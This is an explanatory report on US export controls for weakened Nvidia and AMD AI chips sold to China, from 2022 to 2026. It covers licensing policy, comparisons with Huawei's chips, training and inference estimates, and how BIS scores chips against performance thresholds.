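# Sales of reduced-capability AI chips to China and the risk that they advance military AI

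## What is a reduced-capability AI chip, and how did its sale to China become an issue?

In the debate over US trade with China, a reduced-capability AI chip is an AI processor that a US company sells to Chinese customers and that is weaker than the company's best. Some are deliberately weakened versions of other chips. Nvidia, which dominates the market, cut down its A100 and H100 to make the A800, H800 and H20, each of which it could legally ship to China when it came out. Others are older models. The H200, which the US government opened to license applications in January 2026, is the same chip that American customers buy, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation is faster. The United States limits these sales to keep the chips from benefiting China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).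 People have disputed whether the weaker chips should face the same limits almost since the first controls of October 2022.

### What an AI chip does

Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images for games. Drawing an image means repeating the same simple arithmetic for many points at once, and AI needs similar computation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the core of an AI model's work is multiplying large grids of numbers. A GPU can do many of those multiplications in parallel.

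AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. In training, the chips process a huge body of data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its outputs are good enough. In inference, they run the finished model, for example to answer a question or label what is in a photograph. Training a large model is one enormous job, while inference consists of many small ones. A chip can be poor at training and still be good at inference. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld, April 2025) described the H20 as slower at training than the chips Nvidia sold elsewhere, but competitive with some of them at inference.

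A large model is too big for one chip to train in a reasonable time, so operators link thousands of chips in a data center and split the job among them. The chips constantly swap partial results, and when the links between them are slow, expensive processors sit idle. A chip's usefulness therefore depends on how fast it calculates, how fast it reads its own memory (memory bandwidth), and how fast it exchanges data with other chips (interconnect bandwidth). A designer can reduce one of these speeds and leave the others almost unchanged, which explains much of the history below.

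### How a US export license works

American law treats AI chips as dual-use goods, which *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) defines as goods with commercial applications as well as military, terrorist or law-enforcement ones. The same chip can train a shopping assistant or a system that picks out ships in satellite images. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the president may restrict exports that could contribute significantly to another country's military potential. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these controls.

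BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes kinds of products, and the regulations set out which destinations require a license for each. BIS created the entry for powerful AI chips, 3A090, in 2022. A companion entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips. The separate Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license even for many lesser goods.

If a chip falls below the limits in 3A090, the seller can generally ship it to a civilian customer in China without applying for a license, unless the buyer or the intended use is itself restricted. If the chip is above the limits, the seller has to apply, and the outcome depends largely on the review policy BIS has announced for that class of goods. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless they find an exceptional reason to approve. The Congressional Research Service reports that some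 lawyers describe this as "effectively barring" the export, although BIS clarified in 2023 that it can still approve individual applications. Under case-by-case review, officials judge each application on its merits.

The U.S. government can therefore loosen or tighten controls on the trade in two ways. It can change the limits that determine which chips need a license, or it can change the review policy that determines how easily exporters can get one. The Biden administration mostly changed the limits, while the second Trump administration has mostly worked through licensing.

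### From the first controls to the H20

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first controls on October 7, 2022, and gave a military reason for them. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), officials said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and to improve the speed and accuracy of its military planning, logistics and autonomous systems.

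The new entry covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other components. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both criteria, but Nvidia could make versions that fell outside the entry by reducing just one of the two speeds. It released the A800 and, by March 2023, the H800. Del Sozzo and colleagues call these chips basically identical to the originals, except that both have slower links and the H800 is also weaker at the high-precision arithmetic that scientific computing needs.

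In October 2023 BIS rewrote the test around processing power, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, told a defense forum that if firms redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day," according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. But BIS had taken a year to control the A800. The H800 had been on sale for nearly seven months, by the count of the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that favored tighter limits. IFP's *The H20 Problem* also reports that the Chinese startup DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models, which surprised many American policymakers, largely on H800s and H20s that it could buy freely.

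Nvidia announced its next redesign, the H20, in November 2023, along with two lesser chips, the L20 and L2. This time it cut calculating power heavily but kept fast memory, a combination that suits inference, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 too would need a license for China. The government said it was worried that buyers might put the chips into a supercomputer, a use it had restricted since 2022. The same requirement applied to the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use, but it booked $4.5 billion, in a quarter when H20 sales were $4.6 billion, NVIDIA (2025) reported.

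### The July 2025 reversal and the 15% share

The stop lasted about three months. In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the Commerce Department would let it resume H20 sales, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied the decision to negotiations with Beijing over rare earth minerals. The Congressional Research Service noted that some former officials objected to linking the two because the United States had previously refused to bargain over export controls.

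In August the White House confirmed that the government would take 15% of the revenue from H20 and MI308 sales to China. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, questioned the legal basis and warned against a precedent that would give the government a reason to grant licenses, Axios reported. The legality is in doubt because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids charging a fee in connection with a license application.

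It is unclear whether the 15% arrangement ever had much effect. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors late that August that the government had expressed an "expectation" of receiving the money but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). A few Chinese customers already held licenses, yet Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China that quarter, according to an earlier Fortune report (2025). China's internet regulator had also raised security concerns about the H20 in the same month that Washington relented.

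### The H200 decision and the 2026 rule

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% going to the US government, and that other American chipmakers would get the same treatment. The H200, like the H100, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation, and California Insider's *Lawmakers Probe Trump Approval of Nvidia AI Chips Sales to China* described the decision as the first to let Chinese customers buy an unmodified Hopper chip.

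The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect in January 2026. It moved the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, provided the exporter meets conditions on American supply, customer screening and testing. The chips are made in Taiwan but must pass through the United States for testing, and the government collects the 25% as an import tariff when they arrive. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of this debatable. Because the tariff exempts many if not all chips that stay in the country, it looks much like a fee for export licenses.

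Sales were slow to follow, this time because of a delay on the Chinese side. By May 2026 BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had still not formally approved the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25. On November 17 Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

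By then Congress was moving to limit chip exports. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive and the leading advocate of looser controls, had resigned days earlier after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer that prosecutors were examining over chip smuggling to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. These events hardened opinion against chip exports generally, though none of them concerned licensed H200 sales. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limits. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang was back as chief executive when he testified to the Senate on December 3, and that within a week the House had put three export-control bills into its final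 version of the annual defense bill. One would bar sales to China of Blackwell-class chips, which are a generation above the H200, for at least 18 months.

### Redesigned chips and older chips

"Weaker chips" differ in ways that matter for policy, though people on both sides tend to treat them as one category. The seller of a redesigned chip chooses which capabilities to reduce, and naturally reduces the ones the rules measure. The A800's interconnect speed was reduced when the rules measured interconnect speed, and the H20's computing power was reduced when they measured that. Such a chip can be well under the legal limit and still be strong at some task the limit was not written to cover.

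The H200 is an older but complete chip, without the H20's imbalance between weak processing and strong memory, and it is weak only relative to newer chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 had 23.6 times the processing performance of the H20, as defined in the export rules, and 3.54 times that of the H200. The H200's gap will widen as newer chips appear, but an H200 already running in a Chinese data center will do as much work as before. Processing performance leaves out memory, where the H20 is strong, so the 23.6 figure overstates how far behind the H20 is for inference.

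### The two claims in dispute

The two sides disagree more about the military risk of selling than about the commercial benefits. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the January 2026 rule, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler argued in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that H200 sales under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. Moolenaar had accepted much of that argument about the H20 six months earlier. In speeches covered by Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership*, he agreed that sales spread American technology as the global standard and bring in money for the next generation of chips. But he objected that export controls exist chiefly to keep American hardware from improving China's military, and that the H20 far exceeded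 what China could otherwise have produced.

That objection rests on two empirical claims. The first is that reduced-capability chips add to China's military capability beyond what the PLA and its suppliers could achieve with Chinese chips or computing power from elsewhere. The second is that restrictions on each chip's performance, the number sold, or who may buy and use them could prevent this while sales continue. The military case against the sales fails if the first claim is false. If it is true, the choice between regulating the trade and stopping it depends on the second.

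## What can a scaled-down chip still do?

How much a redesigned chip can still do depends on the job and on which speed Nvidia reduced. DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) that the links between H800 chips run at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100.

Slow links between chips matter less if the chips can keep calculating while data is in transit. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training schedule built to do this, called DualPipe, in which a chip works on one batch of text while the results for another travel between machines. DeepSeek also saved enough memory to avoid tensor parallelism, a common method that splits each multiplication among several chips and keeps the links busy. DeepSeek reports that calculation overlapped with almost all of the communication time. If so, the H800's slower links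 mainly created extra engineering work for DeepSeek and wasted little computing time.

Nvidia made the H20 about 85% slower at arithmetic than the H100, but kept the links between chips at full speed and gave it more and faster memory. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has 76% more memory and 43% more memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

| Chip | Arithmetic, 8-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Link bandwidth (GB/s) | Power (watts) |
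|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 700 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | about 400 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 180 | 8.0 | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 780 (16-bit) | 128 | 3.2 | 784 | not given |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 144 | 4.0 | 2,000 | not given |

The H100 and H200 figures come from an Nvidia data sheet and product page. NVIDIA (2026) lists totals for a set of eight B200s, so the B200 row shows one eighth of those totals. Its power figure comes from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. The H20 figures come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, except for power draw, which is inferred from TrendForce's estimate that a 600-watt Huawei card draws roughly 1.5 times as much as the H20. Nvidia often advertises speeds twice as high as these, assuming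 that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The export rules also exclude those higher figures.

Huawei's figures are less certain. Those for the 950DT come from a speech that the Huawei executive Eric Xu gave more than a year before the chip was due (*Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, 2025). Xu also said that 384 of the older 910C chips together deliver 300 petaflops, or about 780 trillion operations per second each. This is presumably a 16-bit speed, because the 910C cannot calculate with 8-bit floating-point numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. At 16 bits, the H100 and H200 each reach 989 trillion operations per second, and the H20 reaches only 148 trillion.

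### How the H20 and H200 compare with Huawei's chips

Moolenaar argued in a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Department that the H20 should be compared with Chinese chips, which he said it beat particularly in memory, rather than with better American ones (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Even then, the H20 led the Chinese 910C only partially on paper, with 25% more memory bandwidth but less memory and less than a fifth of the arithmetic speed.

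Huawei's chips probably perform worse than their specifications suggest, though. IFP cited reports that the 910C reached around 60% of the H100's performance at inference, whereas its memory bandwidth alone would suggest 96%. IFP also gave Nvidia's software, which most AI developers already use, as a reason to prefer Nvidia's chips. Huawei does not always deliver the specifications it announces, either. Xu promised 128 GB of memory and 1.6 terabytes per second of bandwidth for the 950PR, a sister chip to the 950DT, but the card that went on sale had 112 GB and 1.4 terabytes per second, according to TrendForce.

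Even so, the H20 has largely lost its lead. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has the same memory bandwidth, 50% more memory and more than three times the arithmetic speed. The first cluster built on it began operating in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026).

The H200 is still ahead of the 950DT, with about twice the arithmetic speed and a fifth more memory bandwidth. When Trump approved its sale, the Institute for Progress wrote that Huawei did not plan to match it until the fourth quarter of 2027 at the earliest. Xu had given that date for the Ascend 960, which is supposed to double the 950's speed and so match the H200's. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that in September 2026 Huawei brought its next generation forward by several quarters.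 The H200 may therefore stay ahead of every Chinese chip for less time than seemed likely in December 2025. A large part of the argument for controls concerns a separate question, whether Huawei can make enough of its chips.

### Why memory limits writing and arithmetic limits training

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read from its memory all the weights the model uses (the internal numbers adjusted during training) and do one multiplication and one addition with each weight.

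When a language model writes for a single user, the chip does about two operations for each byte it reads from memory, if each weight takes up one byte. An H100 can do about 590 operations in the time it needs to read one byte, so more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while the chip reads from memory. An H20 can do only 74, but that is still far more than two, so Nvidia removed capacity that this kind of work hardly uses.

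Training is different because the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens at once and use each weight it reads for all of them. Arithmetic speed is therefore usually the first limit it reaches. The same applies when a model processes a user's prompt before answering, a stage called prefill. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for generating text and training. Xu said that training also needs high bandwidth to memory and between chips, so a chip with fast arithmetic but low bandwidth would train models poorly.

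Take Qwen-2.5 72B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 72 billion weights. At one byte per weight it occupies 72 GB, and a chip has to read all of that for every token. Dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the model gives the highest speed at which one chip could write for one user:

- H20: 4,000 GB per second ÷ 72 GB = 56 tokens per second
- H100: 3,350 GB per second ÷ 72 GB = 47 tokens per second

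The H20 comes out 19% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP's *The H20 Problem* gives a similar figure, 20%, from a 2023 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis. An H200 would reach 67.

However, operators seldom serve one user at a time. They group requests so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for everyone in the group. When running Qwen, an H20 reaches its maximum computing speed at about 37 simultaneous users, and an H100 at about 295. From around 45 users, the H100 produces more text in total, and with several hundred it produces nearly seven times as much. The claim that the H20 is "20% faster" is therefore true for small groups but wrong for a busy chatbot that answers short questions.

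The H20 compares better with the H100 when conversations are long. A chip running the model stores intermediate results for every token in a conversation to avoid recomputing them, and it cannot share these results between users. Zhao and colleagues put this storage at 328 kilobytes per token for Qwen, or about 10.5 GB for a 32,000-token conversation. An H100 holding the model has 8 GB left, which is too little for one such conversation, while an H20 has room for two.

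Memory size matters for larger models too. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 GB at one byte each. A standard server with eight H20s has 768 GB of memory, enough to hold the whole model, while one with eight H100s has only 640 GB.

Operators of very large models often spread them over many chips, and the links between those chips can then limit speed. DeepSeek uses groups of 144 H800s to generate text, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Zhao and colleagues calculated that ordinary network connections between servers would limit DeepSeek's V3 model to about 67 tokens per second for each user, however fast the chips were. They calculated a limit of about 1,200 for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 Blackwell chips with much faster links. The second figure was untested when they published it, but it suggests that comparing single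 chips understates the lead of the newest American systems, since the H200's fast links join only eight chips.

### Training DeepSeek-V3 on H20s

Training should be the H20's weak point, because it is usually limited by how fast a chip does arithmetic. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test because DeepSeek published how much computing it used. The training took 2.788 million H800 hours, of which 2.664 million went to the main run on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s would need 57 days for the whole job. In DeepSeek's own tests, the model was comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading American models of 2024.

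DeepSeek's numbers for V3's final training run are at least plausible, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubt them. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training at 250 billion operations per token, which implies that each H800 averaged about 386 trillion operations per second. That is a fifth of the chip's 8-bit peak, an ordinary rate of use.

The H800 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, so the conversion to H20s takes three steps:

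- 1,979 ÷ 296 = 6.7, the number of H20s that match one H800 in arithmetic
- 2.788 million × 6.7 = about 18.6 million H20 hours
- 18.6 million ÷ 20,000 chips = 932 hours, or 39 days

A company with 20,000 H20s could therefore have trained the model faster than DeepSeek did. Those chips would cost about $240 million at IFP's average price of about $12,000 each. IFP estimated that China already had roughly a million H20s in April 2025, so 20,000 would be about 2% of its supply.

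The estimate assumes that H20s would run at the same fraction of their peak speed as DeepSeek's H800s. The H20s might do better, since they have full-speed links and fast memory to supply a much slower processor. At two fifths of peak instead of one fifth, the run would take 19 days. But 20,000 chips are much harder to coordinate than 2,048, because each gets a smaller share of the work, more of them break down, and the network has to be larger. The estimate also leaves out failed experiments and earlier research, as DeepSeek's own total does, so a developer starting from nothing would need considerably more computing than the final run.

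V3 is not an especially demanding model either. It uses only 37 billion of its weights for any one token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, uses all 405 billion, and it took 30.84 million H100 hours to train, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. The same conversion gives 206 million H20 hours, or 14 months on 20,000 chips.

### When a cluster of H20s counts as a supercomputer

When the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it cited a restriction on supercomputers. That restriction applies only to systems that can reach 100 petaflops at double precision (64-bit numbers) or 200 petaflops at single precision (32-bit numbers) within 41,600 cubic feet.

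The number of H20s needed to reach 200 petaflops depends on what counts as single precision. In the standard 32-bit format, an H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second, so it takes about 4,550 chips. The Select Committee used that figure in its July 2025 letter. Nvidia's chips also support TF32, a faster format that keeps fewer digits. An H20 performs 74 trillion operations per second in TF32, and IFP uses that rate to arrive at about 2,700 chips. It estimates that they would fit into about 15,300 cubic feet, well within the space limit.

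The H20 orders were so large that the choice of format hardly matters. IFP wrote in April 2025 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million of the chips for $16 billion. To stay below the limit, the companies would have had to divide the chips among nearly 500 separate clusters, or about 290 by the Select Committee's count. AI companies normally concentrate their chips in large clusters, which are more efficient. Even by the Select Committee's more lenient count, the 20,000 chips in the training example would be more than four times the limit.

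IFP also accused particular companies, on weaker evidence. It argued that Tencent had probably already built an illegal cluster, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. This assumes that Tencent used H20s for the main training. IFP cites an independent analysis in support, but Tencent's published code mentions H20s in instructions for fine-tuning, a much smaller job. IFP thought that DeepSeek's cluster was probably in breach too, but that is true only if TF32 performance counts. In the standard format, 2,048 H800s reach about 137 petaflops, which is below the limit.

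### Why inference became more valuable

When the October 2022 controls came out, developers improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more text. A chip that was good only at inference could run a finished model but did little to help produce a better one. IFP's main argument against the H20 was that inference chips had since become useful for improving models, and the rules had not been updated to reflect this.

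Reasoning models were one cause of the growth in inference. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and up to a point, more steps improve the answer. An operator can therefore get better results from the same model by using more computing for inference. Even before these models appeared, Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated in February 2024 that customers used its chips for inference about 40% of the time, up from 10% six or seven years earlier. Analysts cited by IFP expected inference to take 4.5 times as much computing as training by 2026.

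Inference has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the attempts that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, and so is generating synthetic data to train other models. A company can run this work on H20s and keep its stronger chips for adjusting the weights. DeepSeek-V3 predates most of this change, which is why its final stages of training took only 5,000 GPU hours.

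AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, further increase demand because they generate output at every step. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* pointed out that China's computing power is scattered over many data centers, which is a serious drawback for training but much less of one for inference.

But agents also expose the H20's weakness, which is slow arithmetic. They read a great deal, including files, web pages and the record of their own earlier steps, and reading takes a lot of arithmetic. Xu made this point when explaining why Huawei was building a separate chip for prefill, the reading stage. In DeepSeek's service, each H800 reads about 4,000 new tokens per second. Scaled down by arithmetic speed, an H20 would read about 600, so it would take nearly three minutes to read 100,000 tokens of documents, against 25 seconds for the H800. An operator can avoid much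 of this delay by using different chips for reading and writing. DeepSeek already runs the two on separate groups of chips, and a company with a mixed stock could put H20s on the writing and something stronger on the reading. The H20 is therefore worth more to a buyer who also has stronger chips.

### What the buyer pays for weaker chips

Defenders of the sales can reply that doing the same work on worse chips costs more, and for training it clearly does. An H20 uses nearly four times as much electricity per operation as an H100. Training on H20s also takes far more room. At four servers to a rack, 20,000 H20s fill 625 racks, while DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would fill 64. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best chip of 2025 offered 5.16 times as much processing performance per dollar as the H20, and 2.57 times as much as the H200. The Institute for Progress's estimate of the extra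 cost of using H200s was lower, with Chinese developers able to build supercomputers that perform about as well as the best American ones for roughly 50% more money.

The extra electricity and engineering may not stop anyone from training on H20s. Training V3 on them would use about 7.5 gigawatt-hours of electricity for the chips, compared with 2 on H800s. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference is about $550,000, which is small next to $240 million worth of chips. The engineering is a heavier burden, but DeepSeek has published many of its methods and others can copy them. For generating text, there may be no penalty at all, because the H20 draws about 100 watts for each terabyte per second of memory bandwidth, while the H100 draws 209 and even the B200 draws 125.

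So the extra cost matters least to a company or army that wants to run finished models or train one about as demanding as V3, and most to a developer trying to keep up with the largest models. Training Llama 3.1 405B in 60 days would take about 21,000 H200s or 143,000 H20s, and the H20s alone would cost $1.7 billion. The problem gets worse with time because the computing that large AI models need doubles every 6 to 10 months, according to estimates that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite.

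Even then, the supply of chips may limit the buyer more than money does. "Money has never been the problem for us," DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in an interview quoted by IFP, in which he blamed the bans on advanced chips. A company in that position can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them, but it needs almost seven H20s to perform as many calculations per second as one H100, and it has to find a seller.

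## How do regulators decide which chips to control?

The US government decides which AI chips need a license for China mainly by comparing figures from a chip's data sheet with fixed limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has changed what it measures three times since the first controls of October 2022. Two of those changes, in October 2023 and April 2025, came after Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the existing limits.

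### How BIS scores a chip

The main figure is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of arithmetic speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Data sheets count this as two operations, which is why the formula contains a 2. Bit length is the length of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, BIS uses whichever gives the highest score.

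Since the speed on a data sheet already includes the factor of 2, it only needs multiplying by the bit length. With the 8-bit speeds given earlier:

- H100 and H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368
- B200: 4,500 × 8 = 36,000

A chip's TPP is easy to double by mistake, either by applying the formula's factor of 2 twice or by starting from the higher speed that Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, which BIS excludes. Either mistake gives 31,664 for the H200, so TPP figures quoted without a calculation may be unreliable.

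Multiplying speed by bit length makes different number formats comparable. A chip can usually do about twice as many calculations per second when the numbers are half as long, so the product stays about the same. The H100 scores almost the same at 16 bits (989 × 16 = 15,824) as at 8 bits.

The other figure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

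The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS counts only the area of logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the density by adding cheap silicon with older transistors. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a density of 19.4. The H20 uses the same die with most of its computing power disabled, and its density is 2.9.

### October 2022: fast arithmetic and fast links

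Under the first version, a chip needed a license only if it met thresholds for both processing speed and interconnect speed. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, gave the thresholds as 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to a TPP of 4,800, and 600 gigabytes per second of interconnect speed. Kendler, who then headed export administration at the Commerce Department, said BIS had designed the controls to apply only to the most advanced chips in existence. Nvidia's A100 narrowly met both thresholds, with 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (a TPP of 4,992) and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

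To prevent one way around the link limit, BIS covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed, according to the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia therefore could not have sold an A100 with a reversible software limit. The A800 and H800 had permanently slower links, so the H800 was legal even though its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

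The link limit also excluded connections to a chip's own working memory, so memory bandwidth did not count toward either limit. BIS was trying to stop China from joining many fast chips together.

### October 2023: total performance and density

A year later, BIS said it had learned that chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as controlled chips. It dropped link speed from the test, as the National Law Review noted, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a license. One passage in BIS's explanation says it kept the link-speed measure, but the legal text contains no such limit.

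BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Suppose a company cut the H100 into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4. The new rule caught such chips through a set of lower limits:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a, the most powerful chips | 4,800 or more | any |
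| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b, less powerful chips | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

BIS put chips in the lower category if it thought a developer with enough money could still train large AI systems on them. Exporters could ship these chips to China under a license exception, but they first had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to object.

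The density limits do not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600. If a company divided the H100's performance among ten chips, each with a TPP of 1,583, those chips would escape every limit. The buyer would then have to connect ten times as many chips, which BIS evidently considered enough of an obstacle.

Nvidia's next three chips for China each fell just below a different limit. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, under the limit of 1,600. The L20 has a TPP of about 1,900 and a density of 3.1, under the density limit of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368, which is 1.3% below the limit of 2,400, and its density of 2.9 keeps it outside the last row of the table.

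The H20 met the density limit only because Nvidia used such a large die. A chip with the same TPP on a die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have needed a license. The rule therefore required Nvidia to use as much silicon as in an H100 for a chip with 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but it did not limit the H20's memory.

### April 2025: the H20's memory and links

By then the government already restricted fast memory sold separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that the rules control high-bandwidth memory chips that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, but not memory packaged with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore still get 96 GB of this memory by buying an H20.

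The 2023 test ignored memory bandwidth and interconnect bandwidth. In April 2025 the US government began restricting chips on both measures, without setting a new general threshold. Nvidia told investors that the government required a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. In practice, the H20's specifications became the limits: 4,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 900 gigabytes per second of interconnect bandwidth.

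BIS can notify companies in this way much faster than it can rewrite a rule. Shortly before the October 2022 controls, Nvidia and AMD had disclosed similar letters covering the A100, the H100 and two AMD chips. But a letter applies only to the companies that receive it. At Kendler's briefing, someone asked what computer manufacturers should do if they used the same chips but had not received a letter. Kendler would not discuss individual letters and said the published rule now applied.

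### January 2026: a limit for license reviews

The January 2026 rule uses performance limits to determine how BIS reviews license applications. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a license, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and its main working memory (DRAM) has a total bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applications for chips that don't meet both conditions still face a presumption of denial.

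BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 is well inside both limits. The MI325X has memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second and a TPP of about 20,900. BIS appears to have set the TPP limit just high enough to include it. The change mainly made complete chips from an older generation eligible and kept out Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security defined memory bandwidth in a way that is hard to design around. The definition covers memory packaged with the processor and memory mounted separately. A company may leave out a connection to remote memory only if it counts that connection as interconnect bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity, and an independent laboratory must check both figures, but neither has a limit.

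The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. The B30A is a closer case. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing it for China with about half the computing power of the B300, its best chip that year. Nvidia has not published specifications, so any test of the B30A is an estimate:

- Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, or about 56,000. Half of that is 28,000, which is over the limit.
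- The B300's memory bandwidth is 8,000 gigabytes per second. Half of that is 4,000, which is under the limit.

The B30A would therefore face a presumption of denial because of its arithmetic speed alone. The results for the main chips are as follows:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Over the October 2022 limits? | Over the October 2023 limits? | Under the January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
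| A100 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | about 2,000 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 3,350 | No | Yes | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | No | No | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B200 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Yes | Yes | No |
| B30A (estimate) | about 28,000 | about 4,000 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last column covers performance only. The rule also requires that a chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and it caps shipments to China at half of what American customers have received of the same product. A chip made only for China would therefore have an allowance of zero. Even a slower B30A would be ineligible unless Nvidia also sold it in the United States and BIS waived the date requirement.

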